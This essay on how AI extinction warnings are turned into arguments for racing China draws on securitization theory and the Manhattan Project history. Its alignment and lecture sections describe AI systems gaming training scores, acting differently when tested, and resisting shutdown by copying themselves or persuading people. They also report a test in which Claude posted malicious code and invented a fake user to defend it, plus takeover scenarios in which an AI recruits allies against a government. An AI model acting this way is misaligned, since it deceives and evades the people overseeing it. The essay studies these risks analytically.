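# How warnings that AI could destroy humanity become arguments for winning the AI race

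## Extinction warnings, the AI race and the idea of co-optation

Some of the people who build, study and regulate artificial intelligence believe that it could cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently unable to steer its own future. Researchers call this an existential risk. The worry is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive work, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. Some people who share the worry want developers to stop or at least slow down, while others want their own country, or an alliance of democracies, to build the technology before a rival (nearly always China) does.

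In 2023, AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited living computer scientists, professors at Chinese universities, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Two years later, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cited both Altman and Amodei for the view that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do.

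The argument for building AGI first is about as old as the statement. The Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* (2023) summed it up as "AGI is inevitable, so the United States should be first", and answered with Paul Scharre's remark that the technology endangers the winners of a race as well as the losers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *The free world must prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness". Aschenbrenner wrote that "the United States must win", because only a healthy lead would leave a margin for error. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, takes the other side. In November 2026 Christiano said of the AI companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now", as Constantin reported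 in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026).

The argument for stopping also involves a foreign rival, which makes the contrast a little less clean. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano wanted the pause to last until the companies could protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argued, China might steal a superintelligence halfway through its development, and the companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw it going wrong.

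### Why some researchers expect to lose control

The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intended. Engineers train a modern AI system by choosing a score that stands in for what they want and adjusting the system until it scores well, rather than by writing goals into it directly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe two ways this can fail. The system may find a way to score well that nobody intended. Or, because many different goals produce the same good behaviour, it may behave well in training for reasons the trainers cannot see and then act differently once deployed. Tests do not reliably catch these failures, because current systems can often tell when they are being tested.

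A superintelligence with the wrong goal would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption. It could copy itself elsewhere or talk someone out of shutting it down. The problem would be manageable if people could always pull the plug, but this behavior could stop them. The AI would not have to be malicious or conscious to act this way. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with engineers who flood an anthill for a hydroelectric scheme even though they have nothing against ants.

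Christiano gave the most prominent recent statement of the worry at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026. Wells's *Driverless* (2026) records a definition of an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would have as little chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He told Patel that the chance for the next year alone was closer to 10% than 1%.

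One piece of evidence in the lectures was a British government safety test of Anthropic's Claude. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the system posted malicious code to a public software site to complete its task. When the human maintainer resisted, it created a fake user to argue that the code was reasonable. Christiano expects more capable systems to do this on a political scale. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) describes the scenario, in which a government tries to shut an AI system down, the system recruits human allies, and ordinary people cannot tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company is responsible.

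These probabilities are one expert's judgement and are not based on a model or dataset, but they at least run against the interests of his own institution. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 and said at the time that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, according to Gibbs's *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (2026). Others are less sure. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. The incidents of 2026 have since strengthened the case for concern, though a system that cheats to finish an assignment is still some way from one that could overthrow a state.

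This account does not depend on the builder's nationality. An American superintelligence that escaped control would be as bad for Americans as a Chinese one. Anyone who argues from "this could kill everyone" to "we must build it first" therefore needs further claims about rivals and about what being first would achieve.

### What "winning" would mean

Speakers use the phrase "winning the AI race" to mean at least three things, and often switch between them. *AI's global race in the dark* (Axios, 2025) found advocates talking about research breakthroughs, technical standards and superintelligence as though they were a single contest.

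In the most literal sense, the winner is whoever builds superintelligence first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a finishing state, which competition over GDP lacks. They think the only candidate is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead in capability large enough for its holder to dominate every rival. Without such a prize, losing would be unpleasant, but the loser could catch up.

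Military superiority is a somewhat looser goal. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes Amodei's call for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", part of what he calls the entente strategy. The paper adds that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it produced a sudden leap in military power and undermined existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons. If AI spread gradually through economies, as industrial machinery did, the leading country might gain no such advantage.

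Winning can also mean market share. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, calls on the United States to win "the race for global adoption" with chips, cloud services and models that beat the competition on price and quantity as well as performance. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* likewise recommends a marathon to spread AI through the economy rather than a sprint to AGI.

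The extinction warning is directly relevant to who builds superintelligence first, if anyone does, but it has almost nothing to do with competition for market share, such as whose cloud services Indonesia buys. The two goals also call for different policies. A government that wants market share will sell its chips as widely as it can, while one that wants a decisive lead will keep them away from its rival.

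Some critics doubt that any version of the race has a finish line. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI knowledge leaks too fast for a lead to last. Their best example is o1, the first "reasoning" model, which OpenAI released in September 2024 while saying little about its methods. The release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model. In most industries four months is a short lead, but it could matter a great deal if AI systems were rapidly improving themselves in that time. Arbel and Tokson consider this possibility and doubt it, and much of the disagreement about racing is over how likely it is.

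### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

In political science, securitization theory describes what happens when someone declares a problem to be a threat to survival. The most cited version comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. An actor with some standing declares that something threatens a referent object, the theory's name for whoever or whatever needs protection. An audience then accepts or rejects the claim. If the audience accepts it, the actor gains permission for exceptional measures that ordinary politics would not allow.

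Suppose a head teacher tells parents that strangers have been getting into the school and that the children are in danger. Theorists call this warning a securitizing move. The head is the actor, the children are the referent object and the parents are the audience. If the parents believe the warning, they will accept locked gates, bag searches and a guard at the door, which they would previously have refused. If they dismiss it, the move has failed.

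E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction, discusses France's state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. It points out that scholars who study how President Hollande framed the attacks as war do not deny that the attacks took place. Similarly, calling AI "securitized" does not imply that the danger is imaginary or that the response is wrong.

The theory's account of the audience is weak. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field, reports that scholars have never settled how to tell when an audience has accepted a threat, although one proposes looking for a change in policy. There may also be several audiences with different powers. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough. Officials and legislators could likewise approve a crash AI programme that most voters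 never asked for.

For AI, the key element is the referent object, the thing to be protected. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analysed 25 American texts and statements. They found that the 2023 extinction statement treats humanity as the referent object and AI as the threat. In "Situational Awareness", they found that the referent object is the "free world", represented by the United States and threatened by rivals such as China. The late political scientist Nathan Sears argued that global dangers tend to go unsolved when great powers put the nation first in this way. But a shift from protecting humanity to protecting the nation does not by itself prove that anything has gone wrong. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that if Washington made AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft, it would also keep them from terrorists.

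### Co-optation and what resembles it

Co-optation means both using an argument's authority for a purpose it does not support and dropping the demands that came with it. A politician who cited the extinction warnings to win funding for a crash AI programme, but left out the testing and restraint that the warnings were meant to secure, would be co-opting them.

A person may sincerely accept the danger, think hard about China and conclude that a careful country had better be in front. That person could be badly mistaken without having co-opted anything. But other people can then repeat the argument for winning and leave out the condition about care. Co-optation refers to what happens to an argument as people use it, so it can occur even when no one involved is cynical.

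Deliberately borrowing the language of national security can also be innocent. Safety advocates know that officials listen when someone mentions China, so an advocate may present better security at AI companies as a defence against Chinese spies while still asking for the same safety measures.

Ordinary commercial lobbying often contains no extinction warning. Arbel and Tokson quote the leader of a technology trade group who defended a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules as "important in the race against China". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a similar case, in which OpenAI argued that copyright restrictions would hurt America's chances. The results may be just as bad for safety, but neither the trade group leader nor OpenAI appealed to the authority of people who fear extinction. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, didn't either, and he openly rejected the safety argument when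 he said that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The AI companies are hard to judge because their leaders signed the warning and also sell the product. A national race could bring them government contracts and lighter regulation. The claim that only careful developers can handle the danger is especially convenient for a company known for care, and Anthropic fits that description better than any of its competitors. These incentives don't show that Amodei or Altman is insincere, but they do make the two men's conduct better evidence of their sincerity than their essays.

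### Four tests

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the argument for racing as a game between two countries. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. They warn that only the order of these numbers matters. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that loss of control is possible, but only if at least one country races, and that it leaves both with a payoff of −10. If the rival holds back, racing is the better choice only while the chance of disaster, p, is below about 7%, because 4(1 − p) − 10p has to exceed 3. If the rival will race regardless, racing is still the better choice when a second racer adds nothing to the danger, because a disaster would hit a country that held back just as hard. Whether the inference is valid therefore depends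 on what the rival will do and on how much more dangerous a two-country race is than a solo run, and an advocate has to argue for both.

Comparing what the advocates asked for with what governments did shows whether the safety demands survived when the argument became policy. A missing safety rule is weak evidence of co-optation, because every lobby loses some fights. The evidence is stronger if the government adopted the parts of a proposal about racing and discarded the parts about safety, and stronger still if the advocates who made the proposal did not object.

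Advocates of winning the AI race should be able to say what would make them stop, such as a model caught sabotaging its own safety tests, or a rival's agreement to limits that inspectors could check. People who want a halt should also say what would let work resume. Christiano has given adequate security as at least a partial answer.

One test of people who argue for racing on safety grounds is whether they use a lead for safety when they have one. A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next, and Aschenbrenner's case for racing relies on using some of it for caution. That could mean postponing releases or moving computing power from building stronger models to studying existing ones. Promises to do this are weak evidence. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum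 cite reports that the company broke the pledge, and it disbanded the team in 2024. The test is also hard to apply because an advocate can always say the current lead is too small to use. Six months may seem ample to outsiders but negligible to the person responsible for keeping the lead, so a threshold set in advance is much more useful than one set afterwards.

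## How the thing to be protected changes from humanity to the nation

A speaker can move from protecting humanity to protecting the nation within a paragraph, and listeners may not notice because each step sounds reasonable.

The warning at first is that a superintelligence might escape the control of its developers, whoever those developers are. The obvious remedy is for everyone who could build such a system to hold off, or at least to agree on how to proceed.

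Then someone points out that China may not hold off. This is a fair point, but it can mean two things. China might build a superintelligence that escapes control, which is the original danger with a different builder. Or China might build one that obeys its government and use it as a weapon against other countries, in which case the threat is the government. Speakers easily confuse the two because both begin with China building superintelligence. But a listener who is left worried about a Chinese weapon has no particular reason to worry about an American one.

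When the threat is a rival's weapon, the usual response is to build a better one first, so the remedy changes from restraint to superiority. But the rival can reason the same way, and each side's attempt to protect itself then threatens the other. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes a warning that countries outside the builder's alliance could see the deployment of a transformative AI as a threat to their existence and feel justified in attacking first.

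*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) suggests that audiences accept this shift partly because nobody has encountered an AGI. People who use a chatbot for their expenses can judge claims about chatbots, but they have no experience that would contradict an alarming account of a future system. Existing rivalry with China makes them even more likely to accept such an account. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), policymakers who equate AI leadership with national security create an almost irresistible argument against regulation, including safety rules, because any rule that slows a domestic company then seems to help the enemy.

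A country can face both an uncontrollable AI and a hostile government at once. But an advocate who cites the danger of uncontrollable AI as the reason to urgently beat a hostile government has left a gap in the argument, because beating that government does nothing to make the AI controllable.

### Sears's account of why states fail

Securitization theory began with states and similar groups, which readily treat one another as threats. It was less useful for explaining dangers to the whole world, partly because such dangers have no obvious audience, since no world parliament exists to vote emergency powers. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) introduced macrosecuritization to cover threats to something larger than a state. The Cold War is the standard example. Each camp claimed to defend a whole way of life, and local quarrels in Africa or Asia became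 part of the larger conflict. The thing to be protected, which the theory calls the referent object, can also be humanity itself, as in campaigns against nuclear weapons.

Nathan Sears used this idea to ask why states do so little about dangers that could kill everyone. He defended the resulting dissertation at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier (2023), and died the following March before turning it into a book.

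Sears says macrosecuritization fails when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents an issue as an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action to survive it, but states respond too weakly to reduce or neutralize the danger. In the original theory, as Mark Salter explains, a securitizing move fails because the speaker frames it badly, the issue is unsuitable, or the audience rejects it. Sears's definition depends instead on the outcome, so a warning that convinces every head of state still fails if they then do too little.

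The dissertation covers ten cases. Sears treated four as at least partial successes: nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter. Sears treated the other six as failures: the international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later "climate emergency", biodiversity loss and AI. Three of the ten cases have a full historical study: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards.

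Sears found that the great powers decide the outcome, because no world government can act for humanity and only a few states are strong enough to do so. These states either reach a consensus or become rivals. Within each state, the view that humanity is at risk and the powers must restrain themselves together competes with the view that the nation is at risk and must stay ahead. Three conditions affect which view prevails: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups influence the government and what they want, and what the leaders personally believe about the threat. When the national view prevails, fear of the other country outweighs fear of the shared danger.

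Sears also used an unusual test for whether a state was a great power: whether it could destroy humanity. In a 2021 paper, only the United States, Russia and China passed. The test helps explain the problem, because the states whose agreement matters most already have the means to destroy humanity and would have to give something up.

Sears's 2022 verdict that the warning about AI had failed deserves some caution, because it came so early. Sears finished the dissertation a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and seven months before the extinction statement, when hardly any head of government had heard the warning. The later diplomacy between Washington and Beijing is a much better test.

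### Does the definition contain the conclusion?

Sears wanted to show that putting the nation first leaves humanity in danger. But "macrosecuritization failure" already means that humanity remains in danger, so a reader who accepts the label for a case has already accepted that part of the conclusion. The other part, that rivalry between great powers causes the failure, is a substantive claim about history, but it is hard to test unless someone can tell whether the powers had reached a consensus without looking at whether they acted. If a treaty is the only evidence of consensus, the claim that consensus produces treaties is circular.

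Whether the Biological Weapons Convention was a success depends on how success is defined. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, asks in his tribute *Nathan Sears* (2023) whether it should count as one at all, given that the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The great powers clearly reached an agreement in 1972, but it is much less clear that they reduced the danger, as Sears's definition requires.

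Belfield also suggests adding the limits on anti-ballistic missiles to the list, as an excellent example of great powers cooperating. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to those limits, also in 1972, while aiming thousands of warheads at each other, so rivalry can't be the whole explanation. A simpler explanation is that great powers give up what they can spare. Germ weapons added little to the power of a country with hydrogen bombs, and stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons suited both superpowers.

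Other scholars explain the failures differently. Florian Rabitz emphasizes uncertainty and unequal capabilities, which make it hard for states to cooperate over any new technology, whatever language their leaders use. The problem eases as states learn more, but by then industries and institutions have grown up around the technology. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) studied nuclear weapons and climate change in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*. They found that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" global threats, treating them as permanent features of life rather than emergencies to end.

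Sears's finding rests on only ten cases, with many possible causes, so it is best read as describing a common pattern. It gives a good reason to worry when officials start describing AI as a contest between nations, but it doesn't show that the contest itself will do the damage or that a purely humanitarian appeal would have worked better. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, shares Sears's goal but argues that states will protect humanity only if they come to see doing so as a matter of their own national security. If that is right, advocates of restraint need to appeal to national security as much as advocates of racing do.

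### When "the free world" stands in for humanity

Some speakers want to protect something between the nation and humanity, such as "the free world" or "democracy", and say that everyone will benefit. Buzan and Wæver treat such creeds as universalisms. A liberal, a communist and a missionary can each sincerely believe that their side's victory would benefit the people on the other side.

Universalist ideologies differ in which states they include. Buzan and Wæver note that liberal democracies readily recognize one another as the same kind of state. Fascist states tend not to, because each bases its identity on its own ethnic nation, and communist states have tended to regard themselves as the only truly communist state. Protecting "democracy" can therefore hold together a larger coalition than protecting "America", and a larger coalition could apply common safety rules to more developers.

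Protecting an alliance rather than a single nation still leaves people out. Lewis-Jones describes NATO's collective defence as national security extended to a wider in-group. Its members protect one another by deterring outsiders. A Chinese citizen belongs to humanity but not to the alliance, and an alliance that gains overwhelming power over China protects that citizen only if it uses the power kindly.

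The best defence of the middle case is that existential risk includes more than extinction, such as a dictatorship using obedient superintelligence to rule the world forever. Someone who thinks this likely can consistently argue that keeping superintelligence out of a dictator's hands protects everyone, including the dictator's subjects.

One way to find out what such a speaker is protecting is to ask whether they would stop racing if the Chinese government accepted every proposed safety inspection but remained a one-party state. If they would, they were worried about losing control of the technology; otherwise, they are worried about who rules. Fear of tyranny is a respectable motive, but it has to be supported by evidence about tyranny, not by evidence that AI systems might escape human control.

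### The atomic bomb, 1939–1946

The argument over the atomic bomb, the precedent that people on both sides cite most, went through the same steps. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany in 1933, was among the first to see that a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb. He tried restraint first, asking fellow physicists in early 1939 to stop publishing results that could help Hitler, but a leading team in Paris published anyway.

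That summer Szilard turned to the government. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt with the help of other émigré physicists, and Albert Einstein signed it on 2 August 1939. The letter explained that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and pointed out that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czech mines it had seized. It made three modest requests, for a contact between the administration and the physicists, money for faster research, and a secure supply of uranium. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which gave the physicists $6,000. The work grew into the Manhattan Project only in 1942, and the project eventually cost about $2 billion.

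The fear was sensible given what anyone knew in 1939. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission the previous December, and Germany had some of the best physicists in the world. But the German army lost interest in 1942, when its experts concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war, and the German effort stayed small. The Americans did not learn this until November 1944, when a scientific intelligence team called Alsos, following the Allied armies, captured the papers of a leading German physicist in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer proof and got it in the spring of 1945, when the team captured a small experimental reactor and most of the German project's scientists.

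The project did not slow down. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where the scientists designed the bomb, testified in 1954 that they had never worked harder than after Germany surrendered.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat is well known for leaving Los Alamos. A Pole who had come with the British team, he had joined because of Hitler and left in December 1944 after learning that there was no German bomb. He agreed to tell colleagues only that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Forty years later, he wrote that Groves had said at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. This is one man's memory, so it is limited evidence. Rotblat also described why others stayed. Some were curious whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers, but he thought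 most were not troubled at all.

The war against Japan gave the project's defenders a fair argument for continuing it. The United States was still fighting a terrible war and had a new weapon almost ready, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944, two months before Strasbourg, that they might use it on Japan. But Japan had never been the reason for the hurry, because nobody seriously thought it was about to build an atomic bomb. The fear of a rival's bomb had justified starting the project, and after that fear went away, the hope of using an American bomb was enough to continue it.

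Some of the scientists then tried to move the argument back to humanity. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, sent the government the Franck Report. The report argued that neither secrecy nor buying up uranium would keep the United States ahead for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to observers from many countries in a desert or on a barren island. A panel of four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later.

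Szilard fell into what *Strategic desecuritization under asymmetry* (Kai He, 2026) calls a security trap. People who describe a problem as a security threat gain attention and money, which the paper calls a security opportunity. But they may also attract stronger actors who take over the agenda, which turns the opportunity into a trap. Szilard needed the government because physicists could not afford to separate uranium on their own. Once the government was paying, it did not need to consult him about the bomb's purpose.

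### The attempt at international control

After the war, the American government seriously tried to establish shared restraint. In March 1946 a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, published a plan that Oppenheimer had largely shaped. They thought inspection alone would fail, because a country could run a peaceful-looking plant and divert the material. Under their plan, an international authority would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, with the plants spread among several countries. If a government seized the plants on its soil, other countries would know at once and have time to respond.

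Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He began, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead", a line that Lewis-Jones uses as an epigraph. It is an especially clear example of humanity as the referent object. But Baruch had added automatic punishment for violators, which no country could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy the bombs and then discuss controls. In July, with the talks under way, the US Navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go forward without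 Soviet support.

Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory while America still had the only bombs, and Gromyko's plan required America to disarm while trusting a closed dictatorship not to cheat.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a journal article that extends Sears's work on this case, offers a further explanation. According to its author's summary, posted as *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, Truman was only half persuaded by international control and Stalin apparently never considered it. The world faced the Collingridge dilemma, in which people do not agree that a technology is dangerous while it is new and easy to stop, and by the time they agree, too much depends on it. Nuclear deterrence then became attractive because it seemed to make major wars rarer.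 The leaders who rely on it get most of that benefit, while much of the risk falls on other countries and later generations.

Stalin's attitude makes it harder to blame the failure on American nationalism. He had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Soviet spies had already supplied much of the design. A more generous American offer might well have failed too. Still, the United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, which is about as large a lead as any country is likely to get, and that lead did not produce an agreement.

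The record suggests that a project begun out of fear of a rival will not stop just because the rival drops out. Groves had a staff, factories and a schedule, and there were other reasons to finish. As far as the record shows, nobody in authority had decided beforehand what the United States would do if Germany had no bomb. Rotblat had decided what he himself would do in that case, which may be why he was able to leave.

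### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Manhattan Project makes a very good story, which is a reason to handle it carefully. *Narrative and nuclear weapons politics* treats the project as an origin myth with political uses separate from the history. People who call for "a Manhattan Project for AI" usually have in mind the brilliant scientists and the deadline, not the German reactor that investigators eventually found to be no threat.

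A more basic difference is that an atomic bomb does nothing until someone uses it. For Americans in 1945, an American bomb was much safer than a German one. The nearest thing to a fear of losing control came in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it could not. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence. Winning the race for the bomb at least removed the danger that had started it, but winning a race to an uncontrollable AI would not.

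The evidence about the rival will also be worse. Goudsmit could read the German papers because Allied troops had occupied the town where they were kept. American inspectors won't have that kind of access to a Chinese AI laboratory, so anyone who waits for equally good proof before slowing down will never get it. The physicists didn't stop even when they had the proof, and stopping may be harder for AI than it was for the bomb.

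AI companies also have a reason to continue that has nothing to do with China, because they earn revenue at every stage of development. The Manhattan Project had no customers, and cancelling it would not have deprived any company of its main product. The summary borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two writers who expect superintelligence to kill everyone. Companies climb a ladder in the dark and earn five times as much at each rung, but the top rung explodes, and nobody knows which one it is. National pride could also give a country a reason to continue, whether or not its rival is close behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites work that describes the race to the Moon as driven by prestige.

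Some of the differences between AI and the bomb favour restraint. Hardly anyone outside the project knew about the bomb before Hiroshima, so the public had no say in whether to build it. The warnings about AI have been public for years, and the companies' leaders signed the best-known one. Unlike Truman and Stalin, governments today also have an example of what happens when control is left until after the weapon exists.

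### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a response to Sears's earlier work, question the assumption made so far that protecting humanity would be the better aim if states could agree on it. Someone has to decide who counts as humanity, what threatens it and which emergency measures will save it, and in practice the strongest states and their experts will decide. Powerful countries have often justified violence in the name of humanity or civilization while excluding whole peoples from both. Hobson and Corry fear that a global security elite would act as an extension of the existing hierarchy while claiming to act for everyone.

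Hobson and Corry also distinguish risks from threats. A threat is close and specific, like an army at the border, so the emergency can end when the army leaves. A risk is something that might happen under certain conditions, and governments can always find more conditions to control. Their example of a risk is Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might let almost anyone destroy civilization. They think that uncritically pursuing security against such risks leads to surveillance of the entire planet.

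The Baruch Plan shows that the worry has some basis. Baruch spoke for the whole human race, but the proposal would have left the United States as the only nuclear power until the last stage. American officials may have been sincere, but that would not have reassured Moscow. Sears raised the same difficulty in a 2020 message that Belfield quotes, asking who defines "humanity" and for what ends, and admitting that his own work had glossed over differences.

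Weaker states can also appeal to humanity against stronger ones. In 2017, 122 countries, none of which had nuclear weapons, voted at the United Nations for a treaty banning them because of what a nuclear war would do to everyone. The nuclear powers stayed away, and Sears lists the ban as a failure. For AI, the objection that such appeals serve the strong applies mostly to the terms of an agreement. A treaty between the United States and China could protect people in Lagos and Jakarta from a runaway superintelligence and still leave two governments in permanent control of the most powerful technology in the world.

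## The premises that turn a danger into a reason to be first

Someone who fears that superintelligence could kill everyone, and who still wants their own country to build it first, has to believe roughly six things:

1. Powerful AI is near.
2. Someone will build it whatever we do.
3. Whoever has it first gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. A rival's victory would be a disaster close to extinction.
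5. Our side would be more careful.
6. Racing adds less risk than it removes.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find the claims about timing, inevitability, advantage and the rival in the usual case for racing to AGI. Those four claims are enough for a nationalist who has never worried about losing control of AI. People who start from the risk of extinction also need the claims about care and total risk, because they have to explain why building a dangerous machine sooner makes everyone safer.

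The ideas that powerful AI is near and that its first owner could dominate the world come largely from people who write about AI safety. Fear of a rival's victory and confidence in one's own side come from geopolitics and are much older than AI. Writers in both fields say that someone will build powerful AI anyway. The claim that racing lowers the total risk is about safety, but safety researchers disagree sharply about it.

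### Is it near, and is it inevitable?

The claim about timing is currently the easiest of the six to defend. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. By contrast, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. But that was in early 2025, before the acceleration Amodei describes, so it is much weaker evidence now.

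AI Now also gives a historical reason for caution. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a programme to advance AI, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate the field, and the programme failed even by its own standards.

The argument from inevitability is that restraint is pointless because somebody else will go ahead. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, described the worry in TIME in 2023 that if a safer lab pauses, a more reckless one, for example in China, may end up controlling the future. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, says the AI safety community has split into two camps, one of which now thinks that superintelligence is inevitable and that their own group had therefore better build it.

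"Inevitable" can mean that someone will build superintelligence eventually, or that someone will build it soon even if the leading country holds back. Only the second meaning supports racing, and it is much harder to establish because a rival's actions depend partly on the leader's. Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) argues that if the West scales up quickly, it virtually guarantees that China will too. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese government mobilized for AGI, so by his own account China had not yet entered the race he was recommending.

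The advocates of racing don't fully believe that advanced AI is inevitable. Aschenbrenner expects the winner to set up a regime that stops other countries from building superintelligence, and Amodei wants export controls to hold China back. Both plans assume that people can stop or at least delay the technology. They seem to believe that only a dominant power could do this. That is a respectable view, but it is a prediction about politics that governments can test by negotiating.

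Some critics reject the premise of inevitability. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) points out that people who fear a doom machine could try not building one, which should be an obvious option. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, thinks that technology follows money and that regulation can change where the money is. Replying to Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". Everyone can also use inevitability as an excuse. An engineer can say that the company would hire someone else, the company can point to its competitors, and the country can point to China. If they all act on this reasoning, together they will build what each expected someone else to build.

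### What the winner would get

Aschenbrenner's main evidence for a decisive advantage is the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition did not greatly outnumber the Iraqi army, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated researchers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Biden administration restricted China's access to chips partly because of a similar belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

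The main objection is that being first may not be enough without an enormous lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. A country at level 30 might well dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. A rival that sees itself falling behind can also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres, or steal its models, which AI companies currently cannot prevent a determined state from doing.

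In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what the lead is supposed to be in. One country might have the best model while the other has more factories, engineers and minerals, which are needed to manufacture drones. His criticism is more useful because he agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He would worry much more about a specific gap, such as a cyberattack that the other side can't detect or repair, than about a place on a leaderboard.

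The argument for being first assumes that the winner will control the AI it builds. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) calls this the unstated assumption behind the race and says it is probably false.

### Who would be more careful?

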